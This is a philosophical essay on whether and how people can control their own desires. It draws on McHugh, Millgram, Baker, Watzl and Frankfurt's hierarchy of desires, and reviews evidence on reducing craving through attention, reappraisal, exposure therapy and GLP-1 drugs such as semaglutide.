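In *Attitudinal Control*, Conor McHugh is more willing to include desire. He uses the term "attitudinal control" for the control people exercise when they revise an attitude directly for reasons, without first forming an intention to revise it. His main examples are belief and intention, but he also lists wanting, admiring, fearing, hoping and regretting as responses that people reason to directly. He doesn't argue separately for wanting, and Scanlon's example of the teacher is a reason to be careful about including it.

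McHugh also holds that an attitude is under attitudinal control only if the person holds it through reasoning, or is at least disposed to reaffirm or revise it that way. Repressed beliefs fail this condition because they persist even when the person sees decisive reasons against them. By the same test, Ruth's interest in the film is under her attitudinal control, but a craving to smoke that persists whatever she thinks about smoking is not.

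If forming any attitude required a prior intention to form it, that intention would require another, and so on, so reasoning could never begin. McHugh infers that people must be able to revise some attitudes directly. He also thinks Hobbes was not quite right to call "I can will if I will" absurd, since it makes sense if it means getting oneself to intend something by intending to intend it. But he agrees with Hieronymi that willing at will, in the strict sense, is impossible for reasons more fundamental than human psychology.

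McHugh thinks people should be glad they cannot believe or intend things in return for rewards, because such a power would mostly produce beliefs without evidence and intentions to do things one has no reason to do. A power to drop cravings would be different. Ruth already thinks she has no good reason to smoke, so dropping the craving would bring her desires into line with her judgement.

People can revise many of their wants directly, through attitudinal control, but seldom just because they want them revised. Attitudinal control is therefore usually not second-order control. Ruth, for example, loses interest in the film because of what she has learned about it, not because she wanted to lose interest. A wish to have different wants is normally an extrinsic reason, so it has to work through managerial control, by leading her to do something to herself.

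### Desires from a pill

Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that desiring at will is impossible in principle. He was arguing against instrumentalism, the view that desires give people reasons to act without support from any further fact. Shemmer (2005) sets out Millgram's argument and replies to it in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*.

Millgram argued that if instrumentalism were true, people could rationally desire whatever they liked, whenever they liked, because nothing about the objects of desire would limit what they could rationally want. To show that they could not, he imagined a pill meant to produce desires, so that people would no longer lack a mechanism for doing so. If Ruth takes the pill and feels drawn to collecting spoons, but sees nothing worthwhile in spoons or in collecting them, Millgram would expect her to think it crazy to act on this attitude.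 In his view, a state is a desire only if the person treats it as a basis for deciding what to do, so the pill has not given her a desire. He concluded that genuine desires must depend on something else, and he thought that feelings of pleasure were the best guide to what is desirable.

Sydney Shoemaker objected that if people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could also change their desire to eat it. The obstacle would then be a fact about human taste, not a matter of principle. Shemmer thinks this objection concedes too much, because a desire for broccoli that depends on its taste has a reason behind it, as Millgram says all desires must. The difficult case is a desire that a person has for no further reason.

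Shemmer replies that nobody can tell whether what the pill produces gives reasons until they know what it is. If it is a real desire, an instrumentalist will say that it gives Ruth a reason to collect spoons. If it is not, the pill has failed to do what its maker promised, but that does not rule out success by another method. Many people also act on desires for things they would think not worth pursuing if they did not happen to want them.

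Millgram could answer that Ruth would still be baffled by her interest in spoons. But people are sometimes baffled by desires that arise in the ordinary way, and they act on them without thinking themselves crazy. His argument therefore seems to depend on a view of desire that an instrumentalist has no reason to accept.

Shemmer thinks it best to treat desiring at will as one more kind of action open to a rational agent. People would need a reason to adopt a desire, just as they need a reason to act, so they would not adopt desires at random. Hume's example of two farmers suggests one possible reason. Their corn ripens on different days, and both would gain by helping each other. But the farmer whose corn ripens first will not want to return the favour once his harvest is in, and his neighbour foresees this and refuses to help. Shemmer argues that the problem arises only if people cannot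 control their desires directly. If the first farmer could give himself the desire to return the favour, he could get his harvest in.

This shows that the power would be useful, but not that farmers have it. Ruth's prize counts against Shemmer because it gives her an excellent reason to adopt a desire, with almost no drawback, and she still seems unable to adopt it. Similarly, a child promised pudding for liking sprouts may eat them, and may even claim to like them, but seems unable to start liking them for the sake of the pudding.

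### Judging what one wants most

Deciding may have more influence when a person's desires are closely matched. Scanlon points out that someone with good reasons to pursue any of several careers can choose one, and that the choice then affects what they have reason to do. Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that something similar can happen when people try to find out what they want most, even if they do not think they are choosing.

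Derek Baker starts from the natural view that one desire is stronger than another if it moves a person more and comes with more intense feelings. These two measures can conflict. He describes a woman who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. She expects only a little satisfaction from another cup of coffee, yet she goes out in the rain to get one. Baker has no clear intuition about which she wants more. Feelings are also hard to compare, since nobody can say what it would mean to feel exactly as proud of running a marathon as pleased by the chance to watch television. He concludes that there is often no fact about which of two desires is stronger, especially in large decisions such as whether to have children.

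In such cases, a person's own judgement can help settle the matter. Baker compares this judgement to a judge's ruling on an unclear law, an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If a law bans vehicles from a park, it may be unclear whether the ban covers skateboards. A judge who rules that it does may mean only to report what the law already requires. But once police and lawyers follow the ruling, the law does cover skateboards.

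Suppose Ruth has to choose between a job in another city and her current one. She thinks over her feelings and past behaviour and concludes that she wants the new job more. She then plans for it, and pushes herself to pursue it when she wavers. Wanting one thing more than another is partly being disposed to choose it, so her conclusion may become true because she reached it. Baker thinks this follows from the ordinary assumption that desires both explain and justify what people do. A rational person who believes she wants something more will tend to acquire motives that fit the belief.

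The effect has limits. If one desire was clearly stronger all along, a contrary judgement is usually just a mistake. Weakness of will can stop a judgement from taking effect, and even a judgement that takes effect may leave some uncertainty. Ruth might settle a close choice between two jobs this way, but she could not end nicotine withdrawal by judging that she would rather be healthy.

One objection is that someone who knows there is no fact to discover has no grounds for reaching a conclusion. Baker accepts that such a person would have to believe something irrationally, but says people are quite capable of this. The situation is probably rare, since few people think about theories of desire when deciding whether to buy a CD.

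Baker insists that the judgement is a belief, not an act of will. This explains why people who ask themselves what they want usually feel they are finding something out. It also means Ruth could not use the effect to win the billionaire's prize, because she would have to believe that she wanted the tonic, and the prize is no evidence that she does.

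## How people change their desires indirectly

Ruth's wish to lose her craving can still affect it indirectly, by leading her to take steps against it. She could turn her attention away from cigarettes, think about them differently, practise going without them, clear them out of the house or take a drug. Any of these might end the craving, weaken it, or leave it unchanged but help her not to act on it. It isn't always easy to tell which has happened, since researchers mostly measure craving by asking people to rate it, and people may give a lower rating because they think they ought to.

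People can use indirect methods before a craving arises or during it. *What is Self-Control?* (Henden, 2008) describes a smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house because she knows she would want one after her morning coffee. It also describes Sue, whose therapist taught her to picture a pair of cancerous lungs whenever she feels the urge to smoke. The thought revolts her so much that she leaves the cigarette alone.

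### Shifting attention

The philosopher Sebastian Watzl tells the story of Christina, who stops outside a pastry shop on her way home from work. She has resolved to go for a run and then eat a salad, and she still believes she should, but at that moment she would rather have a cookie. Plausibly, people who choose intentionally between two options take the one they prefer. If so, Christina will eat the cookie, and self-control looks impossible. If she doesn't really prefer the cookie, she doesn't need self-control. Some philosophers have concluded that people must have a special faculty of willpower that lets them act against their preferences.

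Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, argues that they need only the ordinary ability to direct their attention. His argument has four premises:

1. A preference leads to an action by way of attention. Christina's preference draws her eyes to the cookies and her thoughts to their taste.
2. A person can prefer an option and still, without inconsistency, prefer not to attend to it in this way. A shopper may want cookies more than detergent but prefer to look for the detergent, because she hasn't found it yet.
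3. If she acts on her preference about attention, she can intentionally break the link between her other preference and the action.
4. If she breaks the link because of her reasons for the better option, she is intentionally exercising self-control.

To support the first premise, Watzl cites an experiment in which people chose between two images. The time people spent looking at each image largely predicted their choice, and a large effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much people liked the images.

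Watzl also uses Walter Mischel's experiments on children, which began in the 1960s. A child could eat one cookie straight away or wait and get two. Children told to keep thinking "I will get two cookies later" gave in sooner than children in a neutral condition. Children held out longer if they thought about something fun, sang songs in their heads, or concentrated on the cookie's shape or colour. Watzl's explanation is that the children who thought about getting two cookies were still thinking about cookies. Self-control therefore depends on knowing what to attend to, and trying hard to keep one's goal in mind can weaken it.

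On this account, Christina can go for her run while still preferring the cookie, although Watzl thinks her preference will often change soon afterwards. These two outcomes are hard to separate because he also draws on a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which preferences depend on the features a person has in mind at the time. In that model, Christina may stop preferring the cookie as soon as she stops thinking about its taste, but she would still give taste the same weight whenever she thought of it. Shifting attention can therefore weaken an occurrent want within seconds without changing the standing want, so she may want the cookie again the next day.

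In *Value-deflationist self-control*, Koi (2026) defines self-control as whatever people do to bring their behaviour into line with an intention when another motive competes with it. The competing motive does not have to change, and the person does not have to approve of the intention. In one of Koi's examples, an injured athlete thinks it would be best to retire but uses a great deal of self-control to keep training. She controls her actions well without bringing her desires any closer to what she thinks best.

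### Reappraising the object

Reappraisal means thinking about something differently to feel differently about it. *Food Attention Bias* lists instructions that experimenters have given people looking at tempting food, such as to imagine that they are already full, think about the stomach ache that will follow, remind themselves that they can save the dish for later, or imagine that something bad has happened to it. In *Regulating Craving by Anticipating Positive and Negative Outcomes*, participants looked at photographs of unhealthy snacks and thought either about the long-term results of eating them, such as dental problems, or about the benefits of abstaining, such as looking good at the beach.

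The immediate effects can be large. In *The Role of Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex in the Regulation of Craving*, sixteen smokers reported much less craving when they reappraised a cue they had learned to associate with smoking than when they only attended to it. However, they knew which trials were supposed to reduce their craving, and the comparison is little evidence of how they felt the next day.

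*Study protocol of a pilot randomized controlled trial* reports that other experimenters have had similar results with users of cocaine and opioids. It also cites evidence that training in reappraisal reduces both craving for cannabis and cannabis use. The planned trial will combine this training with a weak electric current through the scalp. It has no results yet, so it is not yet evidence that brain stimulation changes what people want.

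A simpler technique is to label whatever prompts the craving. *Cue labeling reduces cigarette craving and associated neural activity* found that this helped smokers, and recommends testing it in large randomised trials.

Moritz, Göritz and colleagues (2019), in *Imaginal retraining decreases craving for high-calorie food in overweight and obese women*, tested a technique outside the laboratory. Of 384 women, some received a manual for changing their response to food through mental imagery, and the rest were put on a waiting list. The technique reduced craving, but women on a waiting list know that they are getting no treatment, so part of the difference may come from what each group expected.

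Reappraisal mostly changes how strong a want is, and the change probably lasts longer if the person believes the new thought. If Ruth imagines that somebody has dropped her cigarette in a puddle, the effect should wear off when she stops imagining it. But if she comes to take the risk of lung disease seriously, her desire to smoke may stay weaker without further effort.

### Exposure, practice and avoidance

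In cue exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face the sight or smell of a drug without taking it, in the hope that these cues will stop triggering cravings. The evidence is mixed. *The efficacy of conventional and technology assisted cue exposure therapy*, a 2025 review, covers 27 studies that compared changes in craving between treatment groups. Exposure therapy did better in 11, the alternative did better in one, and the other 15 found no significant difference. The results were worst for nicotine, where exposure did better in only a quarter of the studies.

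Of the 30 studies in the review that tracked craving within each group, 17 found that it fell in both the exposure group and the control group. Many of these people would apparently have improved without exposure therapy, so a fall in craving after treatment is weak evidence by itself that the treatment worked.

The pooled results look better for eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a therapy best known for treating trauma, in which patients recall distressing memories while moving their eyes from side to side. *Therapeutic effects of eye movement desensitization and reprocessing for substance use disorders* combines 14 studies and reports an average reduction in craving of 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.70). This estimate may be too high, because one of the tests for publication bias suggested that studies with disappointing results may be missing.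 The effect was smaller in smokers than in people with alcohol problems.

Exposure can also create a want, if people consume the thing instead of just looking at it. Many adults like coffee or olives only because they kept tasting them. Someone who keeps ordering olives in the hope of coming to like them is deliberately using a process that usually happens unplanned.

Practising resistance to a desire may strengthen a person's restraint more than it weakens the desire. *Self-regulation training generalizability using the regulation of craving task* (Torres Morillo, Pasqualini and colleagues, 2024) reports that smokers who practised delaying their first cigarette of the day for two weeks showed more activity in brain regions involved in self-regulation when they saw smoking cues. These smokers may have become better at holding back, but the greater activity does not show that they wanted cigarettes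 less.

Avoiding cues stops a craving from arising but may leave the standing desire in place. Ruth might spend a fortnight in the mountains without thinking of smoking, then want a cigarette as soon as she passes her old café. If she stays away long enough, the desire itself may fade. But avoidance also keeps her from sitting in the café without smoking, which is the experience exposure therapy is meant to provide.

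### Drugs that reduce craving

The clearest recent evidence that a drug can change what a person wants comes from GLP-1 drugs, medicines for diabetes and obesity that imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) recounts how researchers became interested in using them to treat alcohol problems after patients unexpectedly reported less interest in drinking.

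According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Study finds GLP-1 medications may have an unexpected effect on drinking habits* (2026), nearly half of the drinkers in a survey said they drank less after starting a GLP-1 drug. Gray (2026), in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*, adds that the survey covered 2,009 American adults, of whom 368 had used the drugs. The survey cannot show how many of those who drank less would have cut down anyway.

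Three randomised trials have compared the GLP-1 drug semaglutide with a placebo in people with alcohol use disorder. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses to people who were not trying to drink less. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) treated people with obesity who had sought help, and also offered all of them cognitive behavioural therapy. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes a trial in which Joseph Schacht and colleagues tested a tablet.

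| Trial | Sample and length | Effect on craving | Effect on drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendershot and colleagues | 48 people, 9 weeks | Lower than on placebo, a medium-sized effect | Fewer drinks on drinking days, but no fewer drinking days |
| Klausen and colleagues | 108 people, 26 weeks | Fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale, against 6.1 on placebo | Share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points, against 26.4 on placebo |
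| Schacht's trial, in AJMC | 50 people, 8 weeks | Everyday craving was lower, but craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory was not | Fewer heavy drinking days, but no significant change in average drinks per day |

Schacht's trial failed on its main outcome, the laboratory measure of craving. According to *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?*, an earlier trial found that exenatide, another GLP-1 drug, weakened the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, but did not reduce heavy drinking days in the sample as a whole. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 of that trial's 127 patients completed it.

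In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, craving fell about two-thirds as much on placebo as on semaglutide. The therapy, the patients' efforts, their expectations or the passage of time could explain the drop on placebo. Semaglutide reduced craving by about 3 points out of 30 more than placebo did, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.1.

Semaglutide might also reduce drinking by making people feel ill. In this trial, 57% of patients on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7% of those on placebo. Singh and Das point out that nausea could suppress drinking without changing whatever sustains the addiction. Klausen and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because the symptoms were mostly temporary. Side effects can also reveal who is getting semaglutide, and in Schacht's trial the placebo group guessed their treatment correctly more often than the semaglutide group did. These guesses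 may have influenced how people rated their cravings.

One result from the trial by Hendershot and colleagues suggests that semaglutide reduces the desire to drink more than it strengthens people's ability to resist that desire. In a laboratory session, the researchers offered participants money to put off drinking for up to 50 minutes. People on semaglutide waited no longer than people on placebo, but those who then drank consumed less. Only 25 participants provided complete data on how much they drank, so this is weak evidence.

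Evidence for other drugs is less consistent. In *N-acetylcysteine as a treatment for substance use cravings*, Winterlind, Malone and colleagues (2024) found nine trials of the compound, with 623 participants in all, and noted that individual trials have had mixed results.

### How long the changes last

Most of these trials lasted for weeks or months, and the effects may not last much longer. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* cites a study in which semaglutide suppressed appetite significantly more than placebo at 20 weeks, but not at 40 or 60 weeks. In another trial, people on semaglutide still had better control of their food cravings after two years. Patients in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* said their hunger and cravings were strongly suppressed at first, but some noticed thoughts about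 food gradually returning while they were still on the drug.

Sources disagree about what happens when people stop taking the drugs. *Food noise as a missing piece in obesity treatment* states that persistent thoughts about food return within days to weeks. *Miracle and/or Minefield?* is more cautious, because trials have measured people's weight after they stop but have not produced comparable data on their thoughts and eating behaviour. People regain about 60% of the lost weight within a year, which is what one would expect if their appetite had returned, but weight regain doesn't measure appetite. For alcohol, Singh and Das report that no randomised trial has shown a benefit that lasts after treatment ends.

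If Ruth's craving returned a week after she stopped taking a drug, we would naturally say that the drug had suppressed the craving without removing it. Suppressing it could still be a form of control, just as people control the temperature of a house even though it cools when they turn the heating off.

### When a caused change counts as control

Ruth may have taken a drug because she wanted to lose her craving. This distinguishes the drug from a bout of flu, even if, as a sceptic may object, both only cause the craving to fade. Watzl makes a similar distinction about self-control. Christina shows no self-control if she goes home because the shop is closed, because her stomach suddenly hurts, or because she remembers her overdue taxes and forgets about the cookie.

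For Ruth to have control over a want in the full sense, the change must meet three conditions:

- It happens because she wanted it. She does whatever changes the craving in order to change it.
- It is specific to its target. She loses her craving for cigarettes without losing interest in food, friends and work.
- She can repeat it. If the craving returns, she can usually get rid of it again.

The participants in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues did not meet the first condition. The researchers had excluded anyone who was trying to cut down, so the drug weakened a want that the participants had shown no sign of wanting to weaken. Patients in the trial by Klausen and colleagues came closer, because they joined to get help with their drinking. The researchers assigned semaglutide at random, but only among people who had sought treatment. Some patients in *A qualitative study of the mental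 health outcomes in people being treated* had hoped that a GLP-1 drug would reduce their appetite, and it did. If they took it for that reason, they changed a want because they wanted it changed.

Semaglutide is less specific. Someone who takes it to drink less will probably also want less food. In Schacht's trial, cannabis users used it on fewer days. The findings on smoking are mixed. Cigarette use fell faster on semaglutide among the 13 smokers studied by Hendershot and colleagues, but not among the 31 studied by Klausen and colleagues. Specificity is a matter of degree, though, and a patient who wants to eat less and drink less may welcome both effects.

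Trials of this kind also cannot show that a person could repeat the change. An average fall of 3 points might mean that everyone's craving weakened slightly, or that a few people lost theirs and the rest noticed no change. Reappraisal experiments are more informative here because the same people lower their craving repeatedly, one picture at a time, but they do so briefly and on an experimenter's instructions. In a better test, people who want to lose one particular craving would choose their own method, and researchers would measure that craving alongside their other wants. The researchers would then check whether the craving came back when people stopped using the method, and whether the same people could get rid of it again.

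Another objection is that people only set out to change their desires because of desires they already have. Ruth, for example, avoids the café because she wants to lose her craving. Henden describes a disagreement about whether this is always true. On one view, Sue pictures the diseased lungs because she has a further desire to do what she has most reason to do. On the other, she needs no such desire at the time, because her training has disposed her to picture the lungs whenever she feels the urge. Watzl thinks the second view is incomplete, since people direct their attention for reasons, much as they move their fingers. On either view, Sue presumably learned the technique because she wanted to stop smoking.

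Even if every such change starts from a want, Ruth can still control the change, unless controlling it requires her to control that want too. The regress of control depends on this requirement.

Watzl's account avoids a similar regress about attention. A preference about what to attend to must work through attention, but a person does not need a separate preference for each step in between. Similarly, someone can pick up a coin without intending each finger movement this requires.

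## Frankfurt's hierarchy and whether the higher desire speaks for the person

When Ruth avoids the café to weaken her craving, one of her desires is working against another. People would normally say that Ruth is controlling her craving. When she gives in and smokes, they would not say that the craving is controlling her wish to quit, or at least not as praise. This way of talking assumes that the wish to be free of the craving speaks for Ruth and the craving does not. Frankfurt's 1971 paper is the best-known attempt to explain why that might be so. Gary Watson (1982) reprinted it in the collection *Free Will*, alongside a criticism he had published in 1975.

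### The will as the desire that moves a person

Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that moves a person all the way to action, or that would do so if they acted. Ruth wants to smoke and also wants to abstain. If she lights a cigarette, the desire to smoke was her will. Her will can differ from her intention. She may go to a party with a settled intention to refuse cigarettes and smoke one anyway, because the desire to smoke turns out to be stronger.

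A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will, meaning the one that moves one to act. In Frankfurt's example, a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. If he spends the afternoon reading the newspaper, he still wants to concentrate, but he does not have the will he wants. The doctor who wanted to crave a drug had no such volition, because he did not want the craving to move him to act.

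Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions make a creature a person. He called a creature without them a wanton. All animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act like wantons. A wanton may work out the best way to get what it wants, and it may put off satisfying one desire because another is stronger, but it does not care which desire moves it to act. Frankfurt admitted in a footnote that his use of "person" was somewhat arbitrary, since a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would still be very different from an ordinary animal.

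### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrated these ideas with three drug addicts. All three have the same physical addiction, and none of them can resist it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction but cannot overcome it. He wants his desire to refrain from the drug to be his will. In Frankfurt's view, by forming this volition he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving. He can therefore say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug, even though the craving is literally one of his desires.

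The wanton addict may feel the same conflict. Perhaps conditioning has given him an aversion to the drug as well as a craving for it, and whatever he does will leave one desire unsatisfied. But he has no preference about which desire moves him, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it. Frankfurt said the addict lacks free will, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he takes the drug freely, and he may be morally responsible for taking it. The craving moves him partly because he is physically addicted and partly because he wants it to, and Frankfurt thought the addict had made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

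### Having the will one wants

Frankfurt defined freedom of the will, by analogy with freedom of action, as the freedom to have the will one wants. For any of their first-order desires, someone with this freedom can make that desire their will or make a different one their will instead. He held that a person with both freedoms would have all the freedom anyone could desire or conceive of.

In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt gave a simpler definition, on which a person wills freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. He called this harmony "volitional unanimity". The change seems to reverse his verdict on the willing addict, whose desires agree at every level although he could not have had any other will. Scanlon explains the original verdict by saying that it is only a coincidence that the willing addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. In the lectures, coincidence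 no longer matters, since Frankfurt said that causes that operate regardless of a person's wishes, or even blind chance, could bring their desires into agreement.

Frankfurt had already observed in 1971 that some people have this freedom without working for it. He thought that some are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort, while others have to struggle.

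Freedom of this sort is therefore different from second-order control. By the later definition, Ruth would have this freedom even if a bout of flu had made her lose interest in tobacco. And if she deliberately halved her craving but it was still strong enough to make her smoke, she would have exercised some control over what she wants without having the will she wants.

### Why a desire about a desire should count for more

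Watson objected that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them a special position. Suppose Ruth wants to lose her craving but also wants to keep it, because she likes the thought of being a carefree woman who smokes. She might not care which of these second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton about them. A third-order desire in favour of one of them would not help, because she might not care whether that desire wins either.

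Frankfurt thought a person could end the series of higher-order desires without being arbitrary, by identifying decisively with one of their first-order desires. He said such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson found this unhelpful. A decisive commitment is arbitrary if it is just a refusal to go any higher. If it is something more, then the desire gets its authority from the commitment and not from its order.

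Watson also thought that people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. When Ruth considers giving up smoking, she asks whether quitting would be worth doing. If she decides it would, the same reasons lead her to want her desire to quit to prevail over her desire to smoke. Her second-order volition then results from her judgement about smoking, so it cannot give that judgement its authority.

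Watson proposed a different division, between what people desire and what they value. He described a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees even a little value in doing what they want to do. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. He held that people act freely when they can turn these values into action.

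One could put Watson's question to his own view and ask why values have more authority than desires. He answers that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values. Someone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent. This is a good reason to think that a person needs some values, but it does not show that each value speaks for the person, because they could give up any one of them and keep the rest.

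### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt replied to Watson in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). He conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", but he still thought that a person could stop without being arbitrary. Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. A person could go on checking for ever, but it is reasonable to stop if their results agree and they have no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict or doubt about a desire can decide in its favour, and the decision makes the desire fully their own.

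The comparison shows that stopping need not be arbitrary. Ruth might check a restaurant bill twice and stop because both totals are £42, rather than because she is bored. But the correct total depends on what she ordered, not on whether she has stopped checking. On Frankfurt's view, Ruth's decision makes a desire really hers, rather than discovering that it already was. The comparison does not explain how a decision could do this.

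In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt replaced the decision with satisfaction, which he defined as having no tendency to change one's condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes it as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. This stops the series. An absence of resistance is not a further desire, so nobody can ask whether the person wants to have it.

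Satisfaction seems too easy to achieve, however. A smoker who has failed to quit a dozen times may be too worn out to resist any longer, and a sedative could produce the same result. Frankfurt accepted at least part of this, since he said in his lectures that people can accept their motives "in weary resignation". Peeters objects that mere satisfaction conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. According to *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, critics have often missed that Frankfurt was trying to show how people can avoid being passive about what they care about.

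Frankfurt's account of caring supplies some of the missing activity. A person with an idle wish to flick away a crumb may be willing to act on it, but would not mind if the wish disappeared. If they care about something, they want to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. By this test, Ruth cares about her health if she would be alarmed to lose interest in it and would try to regain that interest. A worn-out smoker who no longer resists smoking need not care about smoking in this way.

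### Whether people can disown a desire

If identifying with a desire makes it a person's own, rejecting a desire should make it external to them. Frankfurt imagined suddenly having a desire to kill his beloved son. He thought he would not really want to kill him, and the desire would give him no reason to do it, not even a weak one outweighed by his love. If such a desire overpowered him, it would control him only by force, without any legitimate authority.

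The philosopher David Velleman doubted that rejecting desires in this way was healthy. He discussed Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Freud thought the repression had made him ill. Velleman concluded that the illness came from something like the cure Frankfurt recommended. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas people can reject a desire while fully aware of it. This answers the comparison with repression, but it does not show that the rejected desire belongs to nobody.

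Scanlon describes a man who is certain that his wife's feelings matter, but they never occur to him spontaneously when he makes plans with other people. He knows this and always reminds himself to consider them. His wife might reasonably appreciate his effort and still wish that he did not need to make it. Scanlon concludes that such spontaneous reactions belong to the man even though he disapproves of and controls them.

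Scanlon also distinguishes whether other people can fairly judge someone for a desire from whether that person sees the desire as part of who they are. Frankfurt's term "one's own" can cover both. He thinks Frankfurt's interest moved over the years from responsibility towards an ideal of mental health. The distinction makes Frankfurt's position on disowned desires easier to accept, because Ruth can refuse to treat her craving as a reason to smoke without claiming that it is someone else's.

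### Desires that someone else implants

Frankfurt's accounts all concern how a person's desires fit together at a given time, and none requires the desires to have a particular history. Critics have therefore asked what happens if someone else implants the higher desires. Watson mentioned the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to be content with their place in society. They might well have the wills they want, but it would be odd to call them examples of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes brainwashing and addiction as philosophers' favourite examples of threats to self-government. Frankfurt's theory explains what is wrong with unwilling addiction much better than what is wrong with brainwashing.

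The objection has a more general form, aimed at compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if every event has a sufficient cause. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* describes Ruppert, who steals a car. Ruppert wants to be the type of person who wants to steal it. He would respond to good reasons against the theft, and he is able to take moral considerations into account. Many compatibilists would say that he acts freely. Now suppose that a team of neuroscientists gave him all of these desires and abilities overnight. The objection runs as follows:

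1. If the neuroscientists gave Ruppert his desires and abilities, he does not steal the car freely.
2. There is no relevant difference between the neuroscientists and the ordinary causes that shape people if every event has a sufficient cause.
3. So if every event has a sufficient cause, Ruppert does not act freely in the ordinary case either.

A compatibilist can take a hard line and deny the first premise, or a soft line and deny the second. Frankfurt took the hard line. He imagined that someone had deliberately made the willing addict addicted, and held that both people might then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, and are each fully but not solely responsible for turning it on.

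In his lectures, Frankfurt applied the same idea to character. He argued that people become responsible for a trait by identifying with it, whether or not they caused it, and that what counts is their present effort to manage themselves. He rejected Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they help to form them through their own choices.

Frankfurt's view is more convincing about responsibility than about whether a desire speaks for someone. Suppose a tobacco company secretly gives Ruth a wish to go on craving cigarettes and removes every desire that would conflict with it. She is satisfied at every level, so Frankfurt would have to say that the craving is fully hers. It seems more natural to say that the company has replaced part of her with something that suits the company's interests.

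Frankfurt can point out that all of Ruth's desires ultimately come from causes she did not choose. But a critic who cares about history need not object to every outside cause. A leaflet about lung disease gives Ruth something to assess, whereas an implant bypasses her ability to assess. The critic still faces a difficulty, because much ordinary upbringing also takes place before a child can assess it. Watson admitted that implants were equally a problem for his own theory, since someone could implant values as well as desires.

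An implanted desire can still be effective. If a hypnotist gave Ruth the wish to lose her craving and this wish led her to get rid of it, she had second-order control, even if the wish was not really hers. So even if philosophers agreed about which desires have authority, they would still have to settle the regress of control, which concerns her power over her desires.

### Two conflicts with the same structure

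The unwilling addict is an easy case for Frankfurt because most readers already sympathise with the higher desire. A harder case is Daniel, an invented character who is attracted to men and grew up in a church that taught him to be ashamed of it. He wants a relationship with a man he knows, and he desperately wants not to want one.

In the notation used for Ruth's cigarettes, both men have a desire W(*p*) and a second-order desire W(not W(*p*)). Each would take a pill to remove the first-order desire and is distressed when he acts on it. Yet most readers side with the addict's higher desire and with Daniel's lower one. They think the addict is afflicted by his craving and Daniel by his shame. A rule that always favored the higher desire would therefore give an answer in Daniel's case that most of them would reject.

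Moving up another level does not settle which desire speaks for the person. Suppose Daniel begins to wish that he did not mind being attracted to men. Many people would see this third-order desire as the start of self-acceptance. Ruth's wish to stop wanting to be rid of her craving is also a third-order desire, but she came to suspect it was just a smoker's excuse.

One possible difference is that Daniel's higher desire rests on a mistake. He wants to lose his attraction because he thinks it is wrong, and if he stopped believing that, he would probably stop wanting to lose it. The addict wants to lose his craving because he believes the drug is ruining his health and his plans, and he is right. This is a sensible reason for siding with the addict's higher desire and not Daniel's, but it depends on judgments about drugs and sex, not on the order of the desires. Someone who shared the beliefs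 of Daniel's church would deny that he was mistaken.

Frankfurt might answer that Daniel is not wholehearted. That may be true of Daniel now, but another man with the same upbringing might wholeheartedly reject his own attraction. Frankfurt would apparently have to treat that man's attraction as external to him, however long he had felt it. On Scanlon's view, it could still belong to him, because it is a regular part of his life.

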